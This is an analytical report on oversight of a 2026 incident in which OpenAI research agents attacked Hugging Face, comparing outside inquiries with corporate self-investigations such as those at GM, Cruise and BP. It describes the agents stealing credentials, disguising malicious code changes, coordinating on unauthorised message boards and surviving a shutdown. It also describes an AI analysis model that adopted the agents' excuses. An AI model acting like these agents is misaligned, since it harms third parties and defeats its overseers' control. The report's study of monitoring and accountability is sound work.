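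In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found the outsiders' report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which disappointed him because he thought it showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which could leave the agents' reasoning to the outsiders because it knew they were covering it. But OpenAI had held the same evidence for longer and had far more staff who understood it. The three outside investigators still told the public a good deal that the company had not, after six days on its premises.

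### A suspect that reads the evidence

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. METR could not query this model, so the team had no way to rerun parts of the attack as Anthropic later did with its own incidents. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore rests largely on their written reasoning and deserves some caution.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. If they averaged only two million tokens each, at three-quarters of a word per token, 1,300 of them would come to almost two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish.

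GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often by running teams of copies of itself, although it also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. OpenAI provided free computing that METR valued at roughly $400,000. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, called it a paradox that people may need AI to investigate increasingly powerful AI.

People usually judge an inquiry's independence by who appoints the investigators and who pays them. METR's policy of refusing payment for such assessments addresses part of that concern, but OpenAI, the company under examination, also supplied the model that read the material. That model, Sol, selected the few passages, out of billions of words, that a human would see. If it passed over something, the investigators would most likely never know it was there.

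The team also needed OpenAI's permission to use this reader properly. Sol's safety filters interfered with analysing hacking transcripts until OpenAI switched them off for the team. OpenAI also set a limit on how much text the team could process, which it raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. METR thanked OpenAI for this help, but a less helpful company could have greatly slowed the inquiry without withholding any documents.

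Sol's work had ordinary faults. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The more troubling fault was that Sol, according to METR, often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied, but both seem to have found this excuse more persuasive than a person would.

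This makes a second opinion from the same model worth much less than it appears. In a hypothetical case where each reader overlooks one act of deception in five, two readers whose mistakes are unrelated will together overlook only one in 25, but they will still overlook one in five if the second reader misses exactly the same acts as the first. The team could run as many copies of Sol as its limits allowed and still get few independent opinions.

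The investigators could check only some of the work themselves, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the whole effort a "slop-vestigation". They read many messages and selected chunks of many transcripts, and tried to verify the most important claims by hand. But they didn't have time to read much of what Sol wrote about the agents' large joint projects and team structures.

He also wrote that the team had no strong reason to believe that Sol would try to sabotage its work, though METR could not rule it out. The findings are probably sound because Sol probably did not sabotage them, but the inquiry could not test this, so the investigators' confidence comes from what they believe about Sol in general. Greenblatt expects the difficulty to grow because agents are getting better at large misaligned projects faster than they are getting better at helping people understand such projects.

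Using a different model would have helped. One made by another developer would not have taken part in the attack, but OpenAI would have had to run its raw transcripts through a competitor's system. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own machines, avoiding that problem, though it would have been less capable. Either would have had blind spots, but they would have been less likely to match Sol's.

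### The publication terms

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The parties tried to agree on wording to show readers where OpenAI had made a cut. The front page states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

This is better than an ordinary redaction right, because OpenAI could have hidden something important only if METR had endorsed a false statement. The protection still depends on METR's judgment of what is important to its conclusions, which could only concern the seven questions.

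Most of the visible cuts seem to protect trade secrets. METR's private report included more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The removal of that context is the hardest cut to judge from outside, because a company's training methods are a trade secret but are also where one would look for its share of the responsibility.

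OpenAI influenced the report beyond deletions. Between 1 and 21 August, the team sent OpenAI six versions of the report, and OpenAI replied with four rounds of comments or cuts. METR says it responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these changes must have been improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and the investigators were working fast. But emphasis and tone affect what a busy reader takes away, and outsiders can't compare the first version with the last.

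OpenAI could read the outside investigators' findings more than three weeks before they were published and drew on them for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. Between visits, the investigators also had to write without access to their evidence. They had drafted the first version on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the next morning. METR explains in at least one place that it could not confirm a detail because the team had already left the building when it added the passage.

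### Whether strict outsiders scare companies away

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and there is a serious argument for its admitted worry about deterring future invitations. No developer had to let METR in, and a company deciding whether to invite investigators will look at what happened to the last company that did. If OpenAI gets a harsh report and a week of bad headlines, while a competitor that says nothing gets neither, the competitor will keep saying nothing and the public will lose the next inquiry altogether. On this view, slightly softening a sentence now is justified if it lets investigators see the next set of transcripts.

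Readers can't tell how much softer the sentence is, and they can't correct for the judgment calls because METR does not say which ones it means. A careful reader has to treat the whole report as possibly a little milder than the evidence, including passages that METR did not soften.

Accepting that argument would also reduce what the company hopes to gain. OpenAI could have published only its own account, but an outside report is worth more to it because readers think the outsiders were free to embarrass it. Every concession that makes the inquiry less painful for a company also makes the report less useful as evidence that the company can be trusted. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore want outside investigators to be fairly strict, though the executive who has to approve the inquiry may disagree in the middle of a crisis.

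There is little evidence so far on whether an embarrassing report deters developers from agreeing to outside inquiries. METR's report was embarrassing for OpenAI despite METR's worries, and the reaction online was close to horror. This does not seem to have deterred Anthropic, which has an agreement with METR for an inquiry of its own. But Anthropic is only one developer, and it has a public commitment to safety, so its example is weak evidence of how others will behave.

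### The case against the inquiry, and the reply

The criticism began the day after publication. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that OpenAI had decided who would investigate and what they would see, despite having so much at stake. They warned that, as things stood, the same would be true of the next incident. They did credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, described the three investigators as some of the most respected people in their field, and accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits.

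Others were blunter. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). He compared it to an air-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI in a letter that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, was also critical in The New York Times in September.

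Wildeford's comparison is partly right. The early messages had been wiped, and the team could not access the main model. But OpenAI had encrypted that model rather than destroying it, and the team eventually received most of the records from the main week. The team also had far more than thousands of pages to read.

David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, criticised METR's relationship with OpenAI more than the terms of the inquiry. He told Nolan that groups like METR have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to stay in the company's good graces. METR's admission about its judgment calls largely supports his criticism. Krueger would have sent dozens of people from organisations that are not trying to build a relationship with the company, for as long as they needed. A group that size would have caught more of Sol's mistakes and been harder to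 rush. It would still have needed AI to do most of the reading, since by the rough estimate above even 30 people would have taken about two years to do it themselves.

The main reply is that there would otherwise have been no outside inquiry. No US law required OpenAI to admit outside investigators. OpenAI admitted the team while its own investigation was still going on, let the team question its researchers, and twice offered more time and data when the team pointed out gaps. METR said this set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents.

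OpenAI set a good precedent on access. A company that only wanted a favourable quotation would have stopped after the first visit, when the team knew least, and the later visits produced the most damaging material. But the next developer can cite OpenAI's example to justify picking the dates, excluding its own safeguards and reserving the right to make cuts. It can also leave out the second and third visits, since they were not part of the original agreement.

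Cotra herself does not think the arrangement is good enough. In a post that Jackson and Ford quote, she argued that people should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Her argument is more persuasive than most of the outside criticism because she had just benefited from such an invitation.

### Model behaviour and management decisions

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) later criticised the inquiry's questions. It argues that a model's outputs result from processes and decisions made by people. OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened their restrictions for certain workloads and chose how closely to watch them. An inquiry that starts by asking why the agents behaved as they did tends to produce a story about strange and unexpected machines. The paper warns that investigators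 who start there risk building the company's defence for it, because people are slower to blame anyone for an event that nobody could have foreseen.

They would rather treat the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They worry that the "rogue agent" framing has also spread to much of the public language around the several US government inquiries into the incident now under way.

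The seven questions fit their description well. They cover the models, the agents' instructions and the test, but not who at OpenAI saw a warning, who decided that the test could go on, or who knew what at the time the company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The investigators had agreed to leave these matters out. But a reader of 91 pages about agents with code names, leaders and collective projects may well see the agents as the culprits.

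The paper goes too far in treating the agents' behaviour as a distraction. Anthropic's experiments showed that two of its models had done similar damage for different reasons and responded to different remedies, which no review of management decisions would have revealed. An inquiry into management also needs to know how the agents behaved in order to judge what managers should have expected. For example, a footnote in METR's report says several OpenAI researchers told the team that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR could not follow this up, but the footnote may be the most important passage in the report for judging whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

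Using the published material, Nguyen and colleagues counted 64 days from the first sighting of the message board to the end of the shutdown. The last part of their timeline covers the days after OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and running them on 25 July. On 29 July, the day it signed the agreement with METR, it found one last version still running. Neither the dates in the inquiry's scope nor its seven questions covered why the shutdown took nine days after the confirmation.

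## Inquiries that companies commission into themselves

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Large companies have long hired law firms to examine what their managers knew and did. These inquiries have produced some of the most detailed public accounts of corporate failure, although the company under examination chooses and pays the investigators.

### How a law firm investigates its client

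The board or the chief executive picks a law firm and agrees with it on the questions to investigate. The lawyers tell staff to stop deleting files, search the company's email and interview the people involved. They generally start with documents and junior staff, so that they are well informed before they interview executives. If the subject is technical, the law firm hires engineers or security specialists to examine it. The lawyers then report to the client, in writing or orally, and the client decides what anyone else will see.

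The company keeps most of the six controls but gives the lawyers it hires unusually good access to evidence. It can order its staff to cooperate and dismiss anyone who refuses. The lawyers who investigated General Motors (GM) in 2014 interviewed more than 230 people in about ten weeks. Those who investigated the robotaxi company Cruise interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). By comparison, METR's team at OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

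### What privilege protects

Companies have lawyers lead inquiries into failures of car parts and oil wells largely because a lawyer's involvement can keep the results out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice. When the client is a company, a court has to decide which employees count as the client.

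In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees below senior management tell a company's lawyers. Upjohn, a drug company, suspected that a subsidiary had made improper payments to foreign officials. Its lawyers questioned managers around the world about the payments, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lawyers can't advise a company properly without hearing from the people who know what happened, who are often junior.

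Attorney-client privilege covers what an employee tells the lawyers but not the underlying facts. A claimant can still ask an engineer under oath when she first noticed a fault, but not what she told the company's lawyers about it. The privilege belongs to the company, so lawyers begin interviews with an "Upjohn warning", in which they explain that they represent the company and that it may later give the employee's words to a prosecutor. This gives an engineer good reason to say as little as possible.

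A related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One, an American bank, relied on this rule after a hacker took data on about 100 million people in 2019. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and had first paid for the investigation from a budget labelled "business critical". It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers suing it, finding that the bank would have wanted essentially the same report even without a lawsuit.

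The ruling makes sense as law, since otherwise a company could hide any safety report by sending it to a lawyer first. But it also discourages companies from sharing their findings after an accident, because the more widely a company circulates a report among the engineers who could use it, the weaker its claim that it needed the report for litigation. A cautious lawyer may advise the client to restrict the report to a few people, leave out the recommendations, or have no written report.

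### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in February 2014. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. This also disabled the airbags. GM's engineers had identified the defect in 2005, according to documents that Huddleston (2014) described.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, for the company's internal recall investigation. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, which Insurance Journal (2014) identified as GM's outside counsel. ABA Journal's *GM hires Valukas of Jenner & Block for internal recall probe* said he would work with GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, even though the conduct of GM's lawyers was also in question. A second firm that would help with the investigation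 had represented GM in parts of its bankruptcy.

Despite these ties, Valukas wrote a scathing 325-page report on 11 years of failure. According to Insurance Journal, he described a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, and lawyers who ignored warnings that GM could face punitive damages. He wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not work out who had decided anything (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). GM dismissed 15 people, including a vice president and a senior lawyer. The cover of Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) is marked "Privileged and Confidential", so GM released a document that it could have tried to keep secret.

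Valukas concluded that Barra and other top officials had known few details of the defect. He also cleared Millikin, the general counsel, and a senator asked at a hearing that July how Millikin had kept his job. Valukas may have been right about Millikin, but a general counsel should not help to investigate his own department, because outsiders then cannot tell whether he was cleared on the evidence or as a favour.

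Valukas largely favoured the explanation that GM's engineers had failed to recognise a danger rather than concealed one. He found that GM staff generally did not regard a car stalling in traffic as a safety problem, because the driver could still steer it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, noted that he relied partly on what staff told him in interviews. It also cited a 1976 federal ruling against GM on what counts as a safety defect, which suggests that the company had reason to know better, whatever its engineers believed. Barra told employees that Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts.

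In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to hide the defect from its regulator. They said that some GM staff had known since the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags and had killed people, but that the company told the regulator nothing until 2014. GM admitted the facts and paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. The prosecutors' account is considerably worse than one of confused committees, although much of the chronology is the same. They charged no individuals, and nothing they made public contradicts Valukas about Barra.

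The number of deaths attributed to the switch also rose. GM had linked it to at least 13 when Valukas reported, but a compensation fund that GM paid for and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran eventually accepted claims for 124. The difference is little evidence that Valukas was dishonest, because GM's count covered a narrower set of crashes and Feinberg accepted circumstantial evidence. But anyone who relied on GM's figure in 2014 would have greatly underestimated the scale of the disaster.

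### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by GM. The car struck her and, according to Cruise's own summary, mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

The company had to explain what its car had done and why regulators had not learned about the dragging straight away. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators and produced a 195-page report in January 2024.

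More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that staff played regulators a video of the crash, expecting it to show them what had happened. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them.

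Readers could take this as severe or lenient. SiliconANGLE's headline, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024), emphasized the absence of deceit, while Rogerson's emphasized the attack on the leadership. Luu, who published detailed notes on the document, read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four had not read it. Most people may therefore see only a one-sentence summary of a long and candid report, which leaves the client plenty of influence through its press release.

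Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, GM. The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and barely covered dealings between the two companies. GM may have had little to do with the response to the crash, but a reader can't check that from a report that GM helped to commission. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators also failed to establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening. This looks like a limit of the evidence, since Cruise gained nothing from the uncertainty.

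Cruise did not have full control over publication. A judge at its California regulator had ordered it to attach the report to its settlement proposal, according to Cruise's filing with the regulator. On the day it released the report, Cruise also disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive. The lawyers therefore had to assume that investigators with subpoena power would check their work.

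Federal authorities reached a harsher conclusion than Quinn Emanuel's inquiry for Cruise. In September 2024, the federal road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In November, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omission to failures of judgment and leadership. The admission does not prove that the firm was wrong about what individuals intended, because a company may admit more than a jury would have found in order to close a case.

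### BP and the level of cause

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. For its best-known report on the disaster, BP asked its own head of safety and operations, Mark Bly, rather than a law firm, to lead the investigation. Bly used more than 50 specialists from inside and outside the company, but BP was still investigating itself. A commission appointed by the president later investigated the same disaster with a wider brief, so the two inquiries can be compared.

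Bly, who led BP's investigation, told reporters that his team worked for BP but that the process was "completely independent", according to the Oil & Gas Journal. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) describes more limited independence. The team worked separately from BP's managers of the spill response, but BP set its terms of reference and decided whether to publish. The team did not record its interviews, ask witnesses to check the notes, or decide whom to believe when witnesses disagreed. It also had limited access to people at Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement, because a company can compel only its own staff to cooperate.

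The team's eight findings trace how oil and gas escaped from the rock and caught fire. The cement failed to keep them out of the well. The crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test as showing that the well was sealed. Signs of flow appeared about 40 minutes before anyone on the rig acted, and the emergency valve on the seabed then failed to close the well.

The reconstruction was competent, and outsiders confirmed important parts of it. For example, the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also found that the operation went ahead although nobody had shown that the well was sealed.

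PBS's *8 Key Failures Led to Gulf Oil Spill, BP Report Says* (2010) noted that BP had blamed its contractors for many of the problems. Transocean, one of those contractors, called the report "self-serving" and accused BP of concealing its own "fatally flawed well design", according to the Miami Herald (2010). Transocean had just as much reason to shift the blame, but a federal judge's 2014 ruling was closer to its view than to BP's. He found BP grossly negligent and gave it 67% of the fault, against 30% for Transocean and 3% for Halliburton.

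In January 2011, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gave a broader explanation of the same errors. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), it traced most of them to "a single overarching failure—a failure of management" at all three companies. The commission called the root causes systemic, and its final report questioned the safety culture of the whole industry, as Rusch recorded.

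Bly's team and the commission were largely answering different questions. Bly's team explained which pressure test readings the crew had misunderstood, while the commission wanted to know why three large companies had let a crew interpret the test without better procedures or support. Bly's team acknowledged this gap and suggested that BP consider further work on "potential systemic issues" outside its scope. BP had set that scope, and it also had to decide whether anyone would investigate beyond it.

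Still, Ben Heineman complained in Harvard Business Review's *How the BP Commission Dropped the Ball* that the commission's 306-page report, too, contained almost nothing about what BP's board and senior executives had done. The commission could have asked, for instance, why the lessons of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had not prevented this one. Heineman thought Bly's recommendations, "buried at the back", were a severe indictment of BP because they called for basic standards and checks that the company should already have had. He added that BP might have analysed its leadership more fully under legal privilege, in which case the public would never see the results.

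### OpenAI's two outside reviews

OpenAI had used a law firm to investigate itself well before the Hugging Face attack. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. New directors then hired WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the company's finances as the reason. Fortune (2024) observed that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

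A later investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker found that OpenAI's inquiry had never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. Many people had assumed that the company was withholding one. Spoken findings are harder for a court to demand or a later board to review, and nobody can compare them with the published summary. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for this choice, such as protecting the privacy of the people who gave evidence. But the public received a conclusion about whether a chief executive should keep his job, with almost none of the reasoning behind it.

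After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had CrowdStrike and other advisers checking its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the harm to others. METR's agreement had excluded the extent of the security compromise, so anyone who wants an outsider's assurance on that point has to rely on CrowdStrike and the other advisers.

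OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Capital One's lawyers had tried a similar arrangement with Mandiant, and it may or may not protect CrowdStrike's work from disclosure in a lawsuit. The phrase "validate key findings" is a more immediate problem for readers, because it could mean anything from rebuilding the attack from raw logs to reading a draft without objecting. METR published its questions, exclusions and doubts, so readers can judge how much weight to give its agreement.

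CrowdStrike also does business with OpenAI. It had announced a product integration with ChatGPT the year before, and on 2 September, a week after OpenAI's report, it announced an expanded partnership to protect OpenAI's coding agents and use an OpenAI model in its own products (CrowdStrike, 2026). Companies rarely settle such a deal in a week, so the two were probably discussing it while CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's account. A security firm has a reputation to lose, and nothing suggests that CrowdStrike got anything wrong. But OpenAI could have chosen a firm that was not about to become a closer partner, or at least mentioned the relationship alongside the validation.

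A strong board could make up for some of this by acting as a demanding client. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can block a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that the committee has the capacity for this role. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee has shown some independence, since its chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

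### Do these inquiries stop short of the top?

The GM, Cruise and BP investigators reconstructed events well. Outside investigators later added to their facts and mostly didn't overturn them, but were harder on the companies about intent, the share of blame and how far up the organization the causes went. That fits the suspicion that commissioned inquiries get the facts right but spare senior management.

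Cruise doesn't fit this theory well, because Quinn Emanuel did blame the company's leaders. But Cruise's chief executive had resigned two months earlier, and the company had dismissed nine other executives before the report appeared. The investigators said least about GM, which was also their client. Valukas, too, was hard on almost everyone at GM except the people he reported to. A better version of the theory might be that these inquiries can blame senior people but tend to spare whoever commissioned them.

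Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2017 the bank's independent directors published the results of an investigation by their law firm. They blamed the former chief executive by name, and the bank took back tens of millions of dollars of his pay, but they were much gentler about their own part. Ten months after the report, the Federal Reserve publicly faulted the board's oversight and barred the bank from growing until it improved.

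An inquiry that a company commissions into itself can still criticise the company's leaders. After the Texas City explosion, BP chose a panel of outsiders, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to assess the safety culture at its refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP's leaders, including its board, had not ensured effective safety management there, and BP published the criticism. However, BP set up the panel only after the US Chemical Safety Board urged it to, and explaining the accident was not part of the panel's job.

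A client might have good reason to want a rigorous investigation. New directors who inherit a scandal need to know whom they can trust, and a soft report that a prosecutor later discredits would leave them worse off than before. Prosecutors also reward candour. When GM settled, they credited it for a swift and thorough internal investigation and for sharing the facts it found. Days earlier, the Justice Department had announced that a company would get no credit for cooperating unless it identified everyone involved in the misconduct, however senior. But these rewards depend on a prosecutor taking an interest, and they encourage a company to be frank only with the prosecutor, which it can do in private.

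We can't tell from the GM, Cruise and BP inquiries how often commissioned inquiries protect the client. Even if only half of them did, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight. These three also weren't picked at random, since they are famous partly because prosecutors and commissions later investigated the same events and found more. An inquiry that got everything right would attract less attention, and so would one that hid something nobody ever discovered.

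Senior managers may also have been unaware of the problems. Prosecutors, who have far greater powers than investigators hired by a company, charged no individuals at GM, and over the blowout itself they charged nobody at BP above the two supervisors on the rig. The presidential commission was independent of BP, yet it did not blame BP's board. Any investigator finds it easier to prove that an engineer misread a gauge than that a director failed to ask a question. Who hires the investigators therefore does not fully explain why their reports contain so little about senior managers.

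A fairer test would compare the same investigator's work for different clients, and Valukas's career offers a rough version. Before GM hired him, he examined the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers for a bankruptcy court and found enough evidence to support legal claims against the bank's former chief executive and several finance chiefs. Lehman's executives had no say in what he published. But they may also have done more wrong than GM's, so this one comparison can't settle whether the client made the difference.

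## Payment, personal ties and the right to publish

A fairer comparison than the one between Valukas's two clients would change only who chose and paid the investigators. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment close to this on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, is probably still the strongest evidence on how much independence changes what inspectors report.

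### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

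The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system in which they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid that auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Pollution from the plants they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This was a modest drop relative to how much readings typically vary, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

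Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported much more truthfully on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. Because each auditor's training and conscience were the same in both cases, this is unusually direct evidence that structural independence matters separately from personal honesty.

The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was rechecked all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. This makes the results hard to apply to AI, where reforms tend to come one at a time. For example, an evaluator that refuses a company's money but still needs its invitation is working under only some of the changes tested in Gujarat.

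Other parts of the experiment are hard to copy. The law required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit, but an AI developer can decline an inquiry. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can interpret a million-token transcript. A second engineer can also check a dust reading by repeating it a week later, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a model was reckless or confused.

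Rechecking is probably the easiest part to borrow, because a second team could reread a random sample of the transcripts the first team classified. If the second team checked one transcript in five, an investigator who had misreported ten would go undetected only about 11% of the time. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it traced 100 random messages to their authors, but that checked OpenAI's selection of evidence, and nobody rechecked METR's own judgments in the same way.

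### Where METR's money comes from

METR has dealt with the payment problem better than most auditors, because an AI company that dislikes a METR report can't respond by cutting METR's income. METR is funded by donations and, to a small extent, by a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

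An AI company could cut off METR's free access to its models. METR makes "significant" use of such access for evaluations, research and engineering. Nobody should object to free access for evaluations, because an evaluator can hardly test a model without using it. Free access for general research and engineering is closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy it.

METR's rule on donations also covers the employees of AI companies but not their investors. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. These donors don't necessarily want gentle reports, since someone with money in an AI company might prefer to learn about a serious danger early. But readers can't tell from a list of names whether METR's funders profit when Anthropic does well.

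### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's team had been visitors at OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

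Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a month earlier that every frontier developer should host such a team. Its members would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would rather let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

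An arrangement like this could considerably improve incident inquiries. The investigators at OpenAI spent much of their six days finding out which data existed and what the terms in it meant. An embedded team would know this before anything went wrong. It might also notice an incident the company had not thought to look for, which would give the company less control over whether an inquiry starts. A resident outsider assigned to look for such incidents might have found Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in sooner than Anthropic did, but this is far from certain because there were so many transcripts to search.

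The same closeness is also a drawback, because people who share an office with a safety team for a year will probably come to see its problems as the team does. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. If other people can repeat a test, they have less need to trust whoever ran it first.

### Accenture as partner and evaluator

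Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard, apart from the tokens. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture, a global consulting firm, differs from the others.

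Accenture was already an important business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it does not depend on Anthropic for survival. It also has far more people than any nonprofit evaluator, which helps when there is too much evidence for a small team to read. But Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so a public finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt its sales as well as Anthropic's. CrowdStrike was in a similar position at OpenAI. US rules generally forbid a firm that audits a company's accounts from running a joint business with that company, regardless of the firm's size.

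### What METR was allowed to publish

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in October and November 2026, under two different sets of terms. They assessed the risks of Anthropic's models and practices rather than investigating an incident, but they are still a useful guide to what a company does when an outsider wants to publish findings based on its confidential information.

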